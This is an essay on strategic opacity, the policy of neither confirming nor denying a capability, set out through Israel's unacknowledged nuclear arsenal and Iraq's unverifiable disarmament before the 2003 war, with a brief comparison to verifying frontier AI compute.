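# Strategic opacity: when states keep rivals in doubt about what they possess

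## What strategic opacity is, and how it differs from secrecy and bluff

Israel secretly assembled its first crude nuclear devices just before the Six-Day War of 1967. It has enlarged its arsenal since then, and no Israeli government has officially confirmed or denied that it exists. Iraq secretly destroyed its weapons of mass destruction in 1991 and kept no record of it. The United States did not believe Iraq's denials that it still had such weapons, and in March 2003 led an invasion to remove them.

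Strategic opacity is a deliberate policy of leaving others unsure what capabilities a state has, by neither proving nor denying that it has them. The term comes from the study of nuclear proliferation, the spread of nuclear weapons to new states. According to the preface of *The Politics and Strategy of Nuclear Weapons in the Middle East*, its author first used the term "semicovert" proliferation, which a colleague, Benjamin Frankel, changed to "opaque". Frankel's *Opaque Nuclear Proliferation* (1991) then collected essays on how newer nuclear states behave in a world that presumes they should not have the bomb. The Hebrew word for opacity is *amimut*.

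Israel and Iraq are the usual examples, but both fit the definition badly. Hardly anyone doubts that Israel has nuclear weapons. It withholds official confirmation of what others already believe, a narrower practice called non-acknowledgement. The historian Avner Cohen wrote in *Israel's Nuclear Opacity/Exemption*, a 2019 statement for the British House of Lords, that the Israeli government refuses to say anything factual about its nuclear activities. Iraq, by contrast, issued denials. Samuel Helfont, a historian of Saddam Hussein's regime, notes in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood*, published by War on the Rocks, that Baghdad had been telling the world for a decade that it had no such weapons. Iraq failed to supply proof, and scholars still disagree about whether Saddam held it back on purpose.

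### Five postures

| Posture | What the state does | What rivals believe |
|---|---|---|
| Open display | Declares, parades or tests the capability | The state has it |
| Full secrecy | Hides the capability and every sign of it | Nothing; they do not suspect it |
| Bluff | Claims or implies a capability it lacks | The state has it, if the bluff works |
| Strategic opacity | Offers neither proof nor denial | The state may have it |
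| Ambiguity about intentions | Leaves open what it would do with forces everyone knows about | The state could act, and might not |

A weapon that nobody suspects cannot deter anybody, but a state may still have reason to hide one. In *Invisible Doomsday Machines*, the political scientists Green and Long (2017) start from the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union has built a device that will answer any nuclear attack by destroying all life on earth, but has not yet told anyone. Announcing a weapon without evidence does little to deter rivals, because they discount claims they cannot check. Demonstrating it is more convincing, but some capabilities stop working once an enemy understands them. In the 1960s, the United States was good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret. After a spy ring revealed it, the Soviets took countermeasures, and the Americans needed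 years to recover even part of the capability. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that states reveal a secret capability more readily when they could duplicate it and when the enemy may be unable to counter it.

A nuclear bomb, by contrast, works just as well after the enemy learns of it, so the reasons for hiding one are political. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) reports one explanation, that an open Israeli arsenal might invite sanctions or a regional arms race. A state may therefore withhold proof either to keep a capability working or to avoid forcing others to react, and a case of one kind is poor evidence about the other.

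Bluff is what people most often confuse with opacity. A bluff rests on a false claim, which an inspection or a war can expose, whereas an opaque state has claimed nothing. But its silence must not reveal whether it is armed. If only unarmed states refused to show what they had, refusing would show that a state was unarmed. Baliga and Sjöström use the term "deterrence by doubt" for discouraging an attack because the attacker cannot rule out that the target is armed. They conclude that it can protect unarmed states only if armed states sometimes hide their weapons too.

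Strategic opacity differs from ambiguity about intentions, although the phrase "strategic ambiguity" often covers both. The standard example of ambiguity about intentions is the American refusal to say plainly whether the United States would fight for Taiwan. The doubt in Beijing is about a decision that a president has not yet made, not about whether American forces exist, so no inspector could resolve it. Such doubt need not be deliberate, though it can look deliberate from outside. Jacques deLisle's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy* (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026) describes an "unstrategic ambiguity" that had grown out of a run of summits and visits. The Council on Foreign Relations' tracker *Confrontation Over Taiwan*, updated in September 2026, attributes deeper uncertainty in Taipei to President Trump's contradictory statements.

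### Whose doubt, and about what

An opaque state must keep the same silence toward at least four audiences: its enemies, its ally or patron, its public and its officials.

Israel needs its enemies to believe it has nuclear weapons while allowing the United States to ignore them. Cohen's 2010 book, as the Arms Control Association's *Wrestling With Nuclear Opacity* reports, describes a policy credible enough to deter and opaque enough to deny. The United States has accepted this policy since President Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached an unwritten understanding in 1969. Even hostile governments may find it convenient. Cohen's statement to the Lords relays the common argument that an acknowledged arsenal would put Egypt and Saudi Arabia under popular pressure to match it. This is one reason Arms Control Wonk's *Amimut* (2011) could present opacity, in Cohen's words, as a "helpful fiction"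 for the whole region. Within Israel, Cohen (2008) notes in *Israel*, military censors make journalists attribute every factual reference to the weapons to "foreign sources". Cohen (2009), in *Nuclear Legislation for Israel*, judged that no other national security policy in the country had as much popular support as opacity.

Outsiders tend to forget that a government's own officials are also an audience for strategic opacity. RFE/RL reported that Charles Duelfer, who led the American search for Iraq's weapons after the invasion, told the Senate that many senior Iraqi officers had been unsure until late 2002 whether their country still had any. Helfont doubts this. He writes that the captured archives show Saddam repeatedly telling his subordinates that no weapons were left, and that the generals who said otherwise had reasons to clear themselves. Both accounts could be partly right, since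 closed leadership meetings did not include the whole officer corps.

When a state stays silent to influence one audience, another can interpret the silence differently. Iraq refused to open its Special Security Organization to United Nations inspectors. The agency had hidden weapons in 1991, and it also protected Saddam against coups. Analysts in Washington took the refusal as a sign of hidden weapons, but Helfont's War on the Rocks article, following the work of Gregory Koblentz, attributes it to fear of a coup. Statements of motive are rarer, but Baliga and Sjöström cite one from North Korea. A deputy foreign minister told visiting American scientists that if they went home and said the North already had nuclear weapons, the United States might act against it.

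Cases of opacity also differ in what rivals are unsure about: whether a capability exists, how much of it there is, how good it is, or when it will be ready. Israel is known to have nuclear weapons, but the size of its arsenal is uncertain. Cohen's 2019 statement gives expert estimates from under 100 warheads to as many as 300. With American stealth aircraft in the 1980s, the doubt was about quality. According to Green and Long, Washington apparently let Moscow learn that stealth worked while feeding it false information about how. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses the F-117 and B-2 stealth aircraft as case studies in revealing some facts about a new weapon for strategic effect. Before the 2003 war, much of the argument about Iraq concerned how soon it might have a nuclear weapon.

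Some of these doubts matter more than others. A handful of nuclear weapons can deter, so doubt about whether a state has any affects its rivals much more than doubt about whether it has 100 or 300. Where the advantage comes from being ahead, as in a technology race, doubts about quality and timing probably matter more.

### Deterrence, prevention and what inspectors can check

Deterrence means discouraging an attack by making its expected losses exceed its expected gains, and doubt alone can sometimes do this. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by defeating an unarmed rival, but would also lose 40 if the rival had weapons. If *p* is the attacker's estimate of the chance that the rival is armed, the expected value of attacking is 10 − 40*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below one in four. An unarmed state is therefore safe as long as the attacker's estimate stays above one in four.

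The same doubt can be dangerous when the attacker is considering preventive war, which means attacking now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Suppose that leaving an armed rival alone gives the attacker a payoff of −50, perhaps because the rival might hand weapons to terrorists, and that a war would end the threat. Waiting is now worth −50*p* and attacking is still worth 10 − 40*p*, so attacking is better by 10 + 10*p*, and the case for war grows stronger as suspicion rises. The numbers are invented, but the payoffs have the same structure as in Baliga and Sjöström's game between a strong state and a weak one. Whether doubt deters or encourages an attack depends on whether the attacker fears fighting an armed rival more than living with one. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue on the blog Duck of Minerva that the United States had a preventive motive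 in 2003, and invaded Iraq mainly to stop suspected Iraqi nuclear arms from causing a large and rapid shift in power.

The attacker has to estimate its rival's military capability because that capability is private information, known only to the rival. David Lake's *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory* lists this asymmetry among the problems that turn conflicts of interest violent, along with the difficulty of making promises that others can rely on. Some private information is also hard information, meaning facts that an inspector can check, such as the number of warheads in a bunker. Whether the leader who owns them would ever give one away is private too, but no inspection can establish it. A state may therefore hesitate to reveal even a successful weapons program, because it can prove that it has the weapon but not what it intends to do with it.

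Verification means checking by agreed methods whether a party is keeping an agreement, and it works best on hard information. The main nuclear example is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Members other than the five recognized nuclear powers promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, the International Atomic Energy Agency's system of declarations and inspections of nuclear material. North Korea announced its withdrawal. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so Israel's silence breaks no promise under the treaty. Iraq was in a much weaker position after its defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, because it had to satisfy United Nations inspectors before the Security Council would lift sanctions. It had destroyed weapons without documenting it, so even a true statement that they were gone was very hard to verify.

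Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at any given time, raises the same issues in different proportions. Companies sell these models, so rivals know they exist. A rival would be unsure about quality, such as what the best unreleased system can do, and about timing. Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the nearest counterpart to nuclear material. It requires many chips and a lot of electricity, which makes it a candidate for hard information, and proposals for AI agreements often suggest limiting and verifying it. A trained model's capabilities are much harder to measure than the compute used to train it.

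### Inferring intent from silence

When strategic opacity works, it leaves historians few documents. In an introduction to the National Security Archive's collection on Israeli nuclear history, Cohen recalls Shalheveth Freier, a former head of Israel's atomic energy commission, telling him that he ordered the staff to stop communicating in writing when war broke out in 1973. The commission's archives remain sealed. The United States does not declassify documents that would affirm its knowledge of the Israeli weapons, although it did release one such document, a 1974 intelligence estimate. Cohen, who has spent decades on the subject, warned readers of his 2008 chapter that its core facts were "tentative and partial". Saddam's regime was also careful about what it wrote down, as PBS (2004) reported from Duelfer's findings.

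The known cases are an unrepresentative sample because they come from leaks, confessions and defeats. A state that hid a capability perfectly and later gave it up would not be among them.

Suspicious behavior can also have innocent causes. American intelligence intercepted senior Iraqis ordering a site cleaned before United Nations inspectors arrived, and Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the intercepts to the United Nations in February 2003 as evidence of a cover-up. Helfont writes that Iraqi records later showed the officials feared a false alarm from the residue of a program that had ended long before. A Belfer Center notice for *Cheater's Dilemma*, a seminar by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, adds that Iraqi officials kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995. Her article *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer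 2020) explains this behavior without assuming a plan to deter anyone. Neither fresh admissions nor continued denial looked likely to end the sanctions, and the leadership had trouble controlling its subordinates.

With so little evidence, people infer motives from results. Israel has kept its arsenal with little diplomatic damage, so its silence looks shrewd. Iraq was invaded, so its evasions look like a ruse that failed. Baliga and Sjöström wrote in 2008 that Saddam "appears to have deliberately chosen" ambiguity. Helfont reports that scholars have since found no trace of such a strategy in millions of pages of captured records. This absence is stronger evidence than it would normally be for a regime wary of putting things in writing, because the records include private meetings in which Saddam said the opposite of what the theory implies.

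Captured archives can establish what leaders told one another and what they ordered, but they are available mostly for regimes that lost a war. Interviews with survivors fill some gaps, but Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group conceded in *Regime Strategic Intent* that detainees who feared prosecution tended to attribute blame or knowledge to people who were dead or out of reach. The group checked their statements against documents where it could.

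Formal models can show that a motive is coherent, meaning that a state with certain aims and beliefs would gain from keeping others in doubt. Baliga and Sjöström assume inspectors who never err and cost almost nothing. This isolates the incentives, but it also means we cannot infer from their results how often real governments act on them. Laboratory experiments, in which volunteers play simplified versions of such games, can establish that changing what players know changes what they do, but not whether a cabinet would respond as the volunteers did. For AI, there are no captured archives to consult, and the main evidence is what governments and companies currently publish, which establishes what they have chosen to show. Omissions are much harder to interpret, since a result may be missing because a company wants rivals to wonder or because nobody ran the test.

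## Israel's refusal to confirm its nuclear weapons

Israel keeps its nuclear archives sealed, so historians have had to reconstruct its policy mainly from American files. The United States spent most of the 1960s trying to find out what Israel was building, and largely stopped trying after 1969. Avner Cohen and William Burr, an analyst at the National Security Archive in Washington, have published many of the relevant documents. These are much better evidence of what American officials argued among themselves than of what Israeli leaders intended.

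### Concealment at Dimona

Israel began building a nuclear complex near Dimona, in the Negev desert, in 1958. In early 1960 an American diplomat noticed the site from an Israeli helicopter and asked the escort, Addy Cohen of the Finance Ministry, what it was. Cohen said it was a textile factory. CNN's *60 years of denial about Israel’s nuclear weapons program* (2026) takes the episode from declassified American documents. The US government worked out the site's real purpose only in December 1960, and within months the CIA estimated that Israel could produce nuclear weapons by the end of the decade.

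American scientists began visiting Dimona in May 1961, as Cohen and Burr wrote in Haaretz. Inspectors from the Atomic Energy Commission, which then ran American nuclear programs, twice found nothing wrong at the complex after tours that the Israelis had deliberately cut short. American intelligence remained suspicious, and Cohen and Burr's *Kennedy, Dimona and the Nuclear Proliferation Problem* links the stage-managed tours to President Kennedy's growing pressure on Israel. In 1963 he warned Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion, and then his successor Levi Eshkol, that American support could be "seriously jeopardized" without reliable information about the reactor. He asked for two visits a year, but Israel eventually accepted about one.

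Inspectors who visited Dimona never found the underground plant where Israel made plutonium for bombs. According to a 2024 Israeli documentary that CNN cites, the staff walled off the elevator before the inspectors arrived. The documentary relied on posthumously released interviews with a former head of the intelligence agency that supported the program.

Israel concealed its nuclear work, and few American officials wanted a confrontation. The National Security Archive's *Duplicity and Self-Deception* reports that most officials in the Johnson administration wrongly believed Israel had no plans to make plutonium for weapons. Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor, disagreed, and told the embassy in Tel Aviv in January 1965 that he was nearly certain a weapons project had begun. The scientists on the last visit, in July 1969, complained that Israel had restricted them too tightly for a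 full examination. They also thought their own government was unwilling to support a real inspection, in which they could ask direct questions.

### The officials who wanted pressure

In 1968 Paul Warnke, the assistant secretary of defense who negotiated the sale of F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, tried and failed to get Israel to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty in return. On February 15, 1969, less than a month after Richard Nixon took office, Warnke wrote to the new defense secretary, Melvin Laird, that Israel either had nuclear weapons already or was very close. He wanted the United States to press Israel hard, starting with an approach from the president. Burr and Cohen (2014) think this memo helped set off the review known as National Security Study Memorandum 40 (NSSM 40).

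Kissinger, by then Nixon's national security adviser, ordered the review in April and limited it to a very small group. He left out the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which handled this subject, and the Atomic Energy Commission, which had run the visits to Dimona.

The officials who took part mostly agreed that an Israeli bomb was bad for the United States. Joseph Sisco, the State Department's senior official for the Middle East, expected it to raise tension between Israel and the Arab states, which would make a superpower clash more likely, and to encourage other countries to seek nuclear weapons. The department also feared that the world would hold the United States responsible. David Packard, Laird's deputy, was most concerned about control. He wrote in July that if the United States did not press Israel, it would be joining "a conspiracy with Israel" that left American security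 in Israeli hands.

The Pentagon wanted to make firm demands of Israel at once, using the Phantom jets as leverage, while the State Department preferred to start with persuasion and get tougher if Israel did not respond. Sisco doubted that either approach would work, because he thought a real threat to the relationship would cause a political backlash in the United States and half measures would be futile.

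Even the advocates of pressure were not asking Israel to give up its program. *Israel crosses the threshold* (Cohen and Burr, 2006) describes an options paper for Nixon that called ending the program unrealistic and aimed instead to stop Israel from assembling finished bombs. At a meeting on June 26, Packard suggested that Washington could accept secret research and development if Israel signed the treaty and promised not to deploy weapons. The CIA's representative told the meeting that Israel had 11 missiles and would have 25 to 30 by the end of 1970, ten of them reportedly with nuclear warheads.

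In a July 19 memorandum quoted in History News Network's *Nixon Papers Recall Concerns on Israel's Weapons*, Kissinger judged Israel more likely than almost any other country to use nuclear weapons. But he also thought that much of the damage would come from other countries finding out about them. "Public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself," he wrote on a draft. According to National Security Archive's *Don’t Like That Israel Has the Bomb?*, he suggested that Washington's real aim might be to keep Israel's possession from becoming "an established international fact". Kissinger was making this argument for opacity before Israel and the United States had agreed on anything. He may never have sent the memorandum, so it is better evidence of the reasoning in the White House than of what persuaded Nixon.

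Nixon would not use the jet sale as leverage. Canceling it would have been politically disastrous at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. When Packard and Elliot Richardson, the under secretary of state, met the Israeli ambassador, Yitzhak Rabin, on July 29, they spoke strongly but made no threat. They asked about the treaty, a three-year halt to Israel's Jericho missile, and whether Israel would promise not to possess nuclear weapons. Rabin gave no substantive answer. He said the visits to Dimona already gave the Americans a close look, but that same month the visitors were complaining about how little they had seen.

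### Nixon, Meir and the word "introduce"

Israel had promised since 1965 that it would not be the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East. In 1968, while negotiating the sale of American F-4 Phantom jets to Israel, US Assistant Secretary of Defense Paul Warnke tried to establish what this meant. He thought a country introduced nuclear weapons once it physically had them, even as unassembled components. Yitzhak Rabin, Israel's ambassador, said his personal view was that a country introduced them only when it tested them or officially and publicly acknowledged them. Warnke later told the historian Avner Cohen that this answer made him realize Israel already had the bomb. President Johnson had instructed Warnke not to force the issue, and each government reserved its own interpretation in the letters that completed the sale.

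On Warnke's reading, Israel would break its promise by building a bomb in secret. Rabin's reading would let Israel build as many as it liked, provided it never tested one openly or admitted to having any. To keep its promise under that reading, Israel would have to stay silent about any weapons it had.

Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone in the Oval Office on September 26, 1969. The State Department had told him that Israel might well already have a bomb, and advised him to press for a promise not to possess one anyway. Nobody has found a record of the conversation in either country's archives. Nixon told his ambassador in Israel that he had dictated one, but when officials asked for it, Kissinger wrote on the request that he had never seen it.

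Historians therefore infer what Nixon and Meir agreed from what came afterward. Kissinger later wrote in memoranda that Nixon had told Meir his main concern was that Israel make no "visible introduction" of nuclear weapons and have no test program. This is close to Rabin's definition. Cohen and Burr think Meir probably admitted, openly or by implication, that Israel had the capability, though they call this informed speculation.

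On October 7 Rabin gave the answers he had withheld in July. Israel would not become a nuclear power, would not deploy strategic missiles until at least 1972, and would leave the decision on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty to its next government. Kissinger asked how a country could become a nuclear power without possessing nuclear weapons. Rabin replied only that Israel preferred its own wording. Kissinger advised Nixon to accept that wording because it resembled the treaty's language and would put a "rationale for standing down" on file. In February 1970 Rabin told Kissinger that Israel did not intend to sign.

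The White House also ended the visits to Dimona without telling the people who organized them. In June 1970 an official on the State Department's Israel desk was still trying to schedule the next one.

It seems safe to conclude that there was an understanding, since both governments acted in ways that fit one. But no document establishes its exact terms, including whether Meir gave any assurance about when Israel might use the weapons, or what Nixon offered beyond an end to pressure. Cohen and Burr describe a tentative arrangement that became a code of conduct over the years, which suggests that later governments worked out many of its terms.

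### How the two governments keep quiet

Israel has never declared a nuclear test. On September 22, 1979, an American satellite detected a double flash of light between Africa and Antarctica, of the kind a nuclear explosion makes. The journalist Arvind Dilawar writes that American intelligence believed it was an Israeli test carried out with South African help, but a panel appointed by President Carter rejected this conclusion. If it was a test, it was undeclared and disputed, and it did not force either government to change its public position.

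Israeli leaders answer direct questions about nuclear weapons with a long-standing formula. When CNN asked Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu in 2011 to confirm that Israel had no nuclear weapons, he repeated that its policy was not to be the first to introduce them (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, 2025). Leaders also occasionally joke about the subject. In a July 2026 speech, Netanyahu mentioned a meeting about a "textile factory" with the head of the atomic energy commission.

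Military censorship and the habit of citing "foreign sources" let Israelis read about the arsenal without their government confirming it. In November 2026, ynet's *מבנה עגול חדש בדימונה* (2026) ("New Round Structure in Dimona") gave detailed estimates of Israel's warheads, missiles and submarines, attributed them all to American researchers, and told readers that the censor had approved the details for publication. *Satellite images reveal Israel builds new reactor at Dimona nuclear research center* (Bar, 2025) similarly attributed the link between Dimona and nuclear weapons to "foreign reports". The censor can therefore let newspapers cover the subject as long as no one with inside knowledge confirms what they report.

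Mordechai Vanunu, a former nuclear technician, described Israel's nuclear weapons program to the London *Sunday Times* in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Kristensen and Korda (2022), who estimate the size of nuclear arsenals, write that such penalties have made others who know about the program reluctant to talk.

Because Israel has not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it does not have to refuse inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no authority to inspect Dimona, as Bar notes, and the agency has stated that Israel does not have to give it information about any nuclear facilities except a small research reactor at Soreq.

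Israel's opacity also depends on American cooperation, because Israel cannot control what the American government says. In 1975 a congressman asked the State Department what it knew about Israel's nuclear weapons. The CIA was ready to acknowledge its belief that Israel had produced them, but the department wanted a vaguer reply. According to a memorandum in the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006), its officials feared that a leaked American statement "would have the effect of fact". They seem to have been right, since other governments can ignore newspaper estimates for decades but would have to respond to a statement from the American government. Washington still withholds the intelligence that alarmed Laird and Warnke in 1969, although it has released most of the debate about how to respond.

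### What outsiders know

Two American statements have come close to official confirmation that the arsenal exists. Former president Richard Nixon told Larry King in 1992 that he knew for certain that Israel had the bomb. In June 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio told Congress, on whether Israel has nuclear weapons, "I think most of the world assesses that they do", which is about as far as a serving official has gone.

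In November 2026 Hans Kristensen and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle of the Federation of American Scientists estimated in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Israel has about 90 warheads, the same as in 2021. Israel National News' *Study* (2026) summarizes their reasoning. Israel had accumulated 800 to 1,000 kilograms of plutonium by early 2025, theoretically enough for 160 to 250 warheads. At the implied four to five kilograms each, 90 warheads would use 360 to 450 kilograms, which could be little more than a third of the stock. The researchers suggest that Israel keeps some of the rest as a strategic reserve, and that the number of aircraft and missiles able to carry warheads limits how many it needs. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a judgment about what Israel would want, and Israel probably has the material to build more warheads if it wanted them.

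Satellite images show the largest construction project at Dimona in decades, but they leave its purpose uncertain. The work includes a deep excavation and access tunnels near the reactor. In September 2025 the Associated Press showed images of the site to seven experts. According to the Arms Control Association, all seven linked the work to nuclear weapons, but only three judged that it was a new heavy-water reactor. Images from 2026 show a circular structure about as wide as the existing reactor. Kristensen and Knight-Boyle caution that there is no evidence yet that it is a second reactor. The existing reactor is nearing the end of its intended life, and the work may be meant to extend that life.

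Outsiders know least about what would lead Israel to use a nuclear weapon and how quickly it could do so. In 1969 Sisco thought the Israelis might follow a "last wire" approach, with every component at hand and only final assembly and testing left to do. American officials could not tell whether Israel was days or hours from a usable bomb, and the operational status of its missiles is still unclear. Israel's intentions are in doubt as well as its capability. Representative Joaquin Castro, a Texas Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs and Intelligence Committees, told CNN that the United States was fighting Iran alongside Israel without knowing "their red line".

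### Testing the benefits

Defenders of opacity credit it with several benefits, and the evidence for them is uneven.

A familiar argument for Israel's silence is that it spares Arab governments pressure to match the arsenal. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, repeated it to CNN, warning of a runaway arms race. No Arab state has built a bomb, but Iraq and Libya both ran secret weapons programs while Israel kept quiet, and the states that abstained had other reasons, including the cost and their relations with Washington. The nearest comparison may be South Asia, where Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India did. This supports the idea that open display provokes a rival to do the same, but it doesn't show that display makes a rival acquire weapons, since Pakistan already had the capability. I expect an Israeli announcement would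 cause trouble for Arab leaders, but I can only guess how much.

It is clearer how ambiguity could help Israel avoid sanctions. The Symington Amendment, an American law, restricts aid to countries that trade in certain nuclear technology outside international safeguards. The advocacy site Antiwar.com, in *Satellite Photos Show Major Construction at Site*, argues that ambiguity lets Washington give military aid without worrying about this law. CNN also lists sanctions and arms embargoes among the possible consequences of openness. But Congress can write exceptions to its laws, and a country that declares its weapons may not be punished permanently. By 2006 the United States was negotiating nuclear cooperation with India, which had tested and declared its weapons. The benefit may also be shrinking, because in November 2026 President Trump suggested that the United States might end nearly $4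 billion in military aid to Israel at the end of the year.

Opacity is also supposed to protect American non-proliferation policy by sparing Washington from having to defend an exception. This was a serious consideration in 1969, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not yet in force and American officials had worried about how they could refuse the bomb to West Germany after letting a small country like Israel have it. Kissinger's solution gave the government a position to put on record. It is doubtful whether opacity still helps, because foreign governments can already see that Washington treats Israel and Iran differently, and the silence prevents American officials from explaining why.

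### The argument for ending the silence

Cohen is the leading historian of the policy and one of its critics. He and Burr argued in 2006 that total secrecy was inconsistent with liberal democracy and a burden on both countries. They said that citizens cannot hold a government to account for weapons it will not admit to having, and that no one can properly discuss a nuclear-free Middle East, or a place for Israel in a revised treaty, while its arsenal officially does not exist. They wanted a new understanding under which Israel would tell the truth. Cohen has also suggested that openness about the history might reduce distrust between Israel and its neighbors.

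The obvious democratic reply is that Israelis like the policy, as Cohen himself has found. Their support matters, but less than it would if they could debate the policy freely, because censorship restricts the facts that might change their minds. Kroenig's reply is harder to dismiss. He argues that even if secrecy is undemocratic, ending it would not justify starting an arms race.

In May 2026 Castro and 29 other House Democrats wrote to Rubio asking the government to hold Israel to the same standard of transparency as other countries (Office of Congressman Joaquin Castro, *Congressman Castro Leads Group of 30 Lawmakers in Demanding End to Ambiguity*, 2026). They wrote that Congress has a constitutional duty to understand the nuclear balance in a region where American troops are fighting, and that it had not received the information it needed about the risk of escalation. They also argued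 that the United States could not have a coherent policy toward Iranian and Saudi nuclear programs while it kept silent about Israel's. Rostampour (2026), in *Democratic Lawmakers Challenge U.S. Policy on Israeli Nuclear Weapons*, calls the letter a rare congressional challenge to the policy of silence.

The lawmakers asked for an answer by May 18, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Castro pressed Rubio again at the June hearing, and Rubio refused to change the policy, as Maariv's *חבר הקונגרס לוחץ על מרקו רוביו* reported. A classified briefing on escalation could in principle give Castro part of what he wants, because it would inform Congress without creating the public fact that Kissinger feared. It would not address the complaint about a double standard, which concerns what Washington says in public.

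Some Israeli strategists want more openness about the weapons to make them more frightening. A June 2026 essay from an Israeli think tank, the BESA Center (2026), called for Israel to move promptly but gradually from deliberate ambiguity to "selective nuclear disclosure", so that it could apply nuclear deterrence more explicitly against Iran and other adversaries. The proposal is based on the assumption that Israel's silence makes its weapons less of a deterrent than they could be.

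### Does it deter?

The record of attacks on Israel gives only limited support to the widely held view, reported by Bar, that its nuclear ambiguity deters its enemies. Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel in October 1973, six years after it assembled its first nuclear devices. According to Cohen and Burr, Israel made no public display of its nuclear capability even at the worst moments of the war. Egypt and Syria attacked territory that Israel had captured in 1967, which suggests that their aims were limited. Fear of the bomb may explain this, but their armies might not have been able to go much further anyway, and the war alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

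Later attacks hit Israel proper. Iraq fired missiles at Israeli cities in 1991. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Tel Nof Airbase*, Iran targeted that base in June 2025 in retaliation for Israeli airstrikes, and published reports place nuclear bombs near it. In March 2026 an Iranian missile damaged apartment buildings in the city of Dimona, according to The Jerusalem Post. The arsenal evidently does not prevent conventional attacks, even on places associated with it. It may well have prevented attempts to destroy the country, but there is little evidence of why nobody has made such an attempt.

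More importantly for the theory, none of these attacks tests deterrence by doubt. Israel's enemies have had good reason for decades to think it almost certainly has nuclear weapons, so any deterrent effect comes from that belief. They had to guess whether a limited attack would bring a nuclear response, and they apparently guessed that it would not. They would have faced the same question if Israel had openly declared its arsenal. Israel's capability was probably in real doubt only between the discovery of Dimona in 1960 and the end of that decade. Israel began the one major war of that period, in 1967, with an air strike, so the period provides little evidence either.

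The case is better evidence of how a state can avoid acknowledging its weapons for more than half a century. Israel's patron, the United States, could have withheld fighter jets but supplied them, and then helped keep the secret. Israel had signed no treaty that would have let inspectors into Dimona. It also did not need to offer proof, because its rivals were already convinced. A state that has no weapons and relies on its rivals' uncertainty for safety would lack this last advantage, and might well lack the others.

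## Iraq's missing weapons and the 2003 war

For more than a decade, Iraq failed to convince the United States that the weapons it had secretly destroyed in 1991 were gone. A popular but contested explanation is that Saddam Hussein was bluffing to make Iran think he was still armed, and that Washington believed the bluff too. Most of the direct evidence for this explanation comes from prisoners under interrogation rather than the regime's captured records.

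### From secret destruction to invasion

In April 1991, the Security Council passed Resolution 687, which set the terms of peace after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear program and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometers, under the supervision of inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency oversaw the nuclear program, and a new body, the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest. Iraq could not resume normal oil exports until it had disarmed.

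According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), Saddam assumed that the inspectors would make a few visits, certify that Iraq had nothing and go home. Iraq therefore declared some of its chemical weapons and missiles and hid its biological and nuclear programs. When the inspections were more thorough than expected, Saddam ordered Hussein Kamel, his son-in-law and the head of the weapons programs, to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons. Duelfer's Iraq Survey Group dates this order to July 1991 and concludes that its purpose was concealment. Iraq also got rid of records that could have proved the destruction. Saddam's adviser Amir al-Sa'adi later compared the damage this decision did to Iraq with the damage done by invading Kuwait.

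For the next four years Iraq admitted roughly what inspectors could already prove. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a study of attempts to coerce Iraq into disarming, gives several examples. At Al-Atheer, where Iraq had worked on turning enriched uranium into a bomb, Saddam let inspectors demolish eight buildings rather than admit what they were for. At Rashdiya, engineers stripped a centrifuge laboratory to its frame, removed the topsoil and rebuilt it without detectable traces of uranium. In July 1995 Iraq acknowledged that it had once produced biological agents, but denied putting them into weapons.

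Kamel fled to Jordan that August and began talking to inspectors. His former colleagues did not know how much he would reveal, so they decided to disclose the information first. Orders went out to release information without restrictions, and Iraq admitted that it had loaded biological agents into bombs and missile warheads.

The way Iraq handed over its documents was less persuasive. According to the Iraq Survey Group, soldiers had already burned about a quarter of a hidden archive when someone thought of blaming Kamel for all of it. They trucked the remaining boxes to his chicken farm by night, and the government then invited UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, to see what it had found. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had just thrown dirt on them. The documents were real, and the CIA concluded in 2004 that handing them over had been a genuine attempt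 to come clean while saving face. But UNSCOM concluded at the time that Iraq had deceived it for years, on orders from the top.

UNSCOM now investigated those responsible for the concealment, which meant asking to enter palaces, military headquarters and the offices of the security services. Two discoveries in 1998 made relations worse. Tests found traces associated with the nerve agent VX on fragments of warheads that Iraq said it had never filled with chemical weapons, although later French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. In July inspectors at air force headquarters found a document listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used against Iran, and Iraqi officials snatched it from the chief inspector's hands. Iraq suspended cooperation in August and stopped all monitoring in October. It gave way in November under threat of air strikes, but UNSCOM reported no progress, and the inspectors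 left in December, hours before Desert Fox, a four-day American and British bombing campaign.

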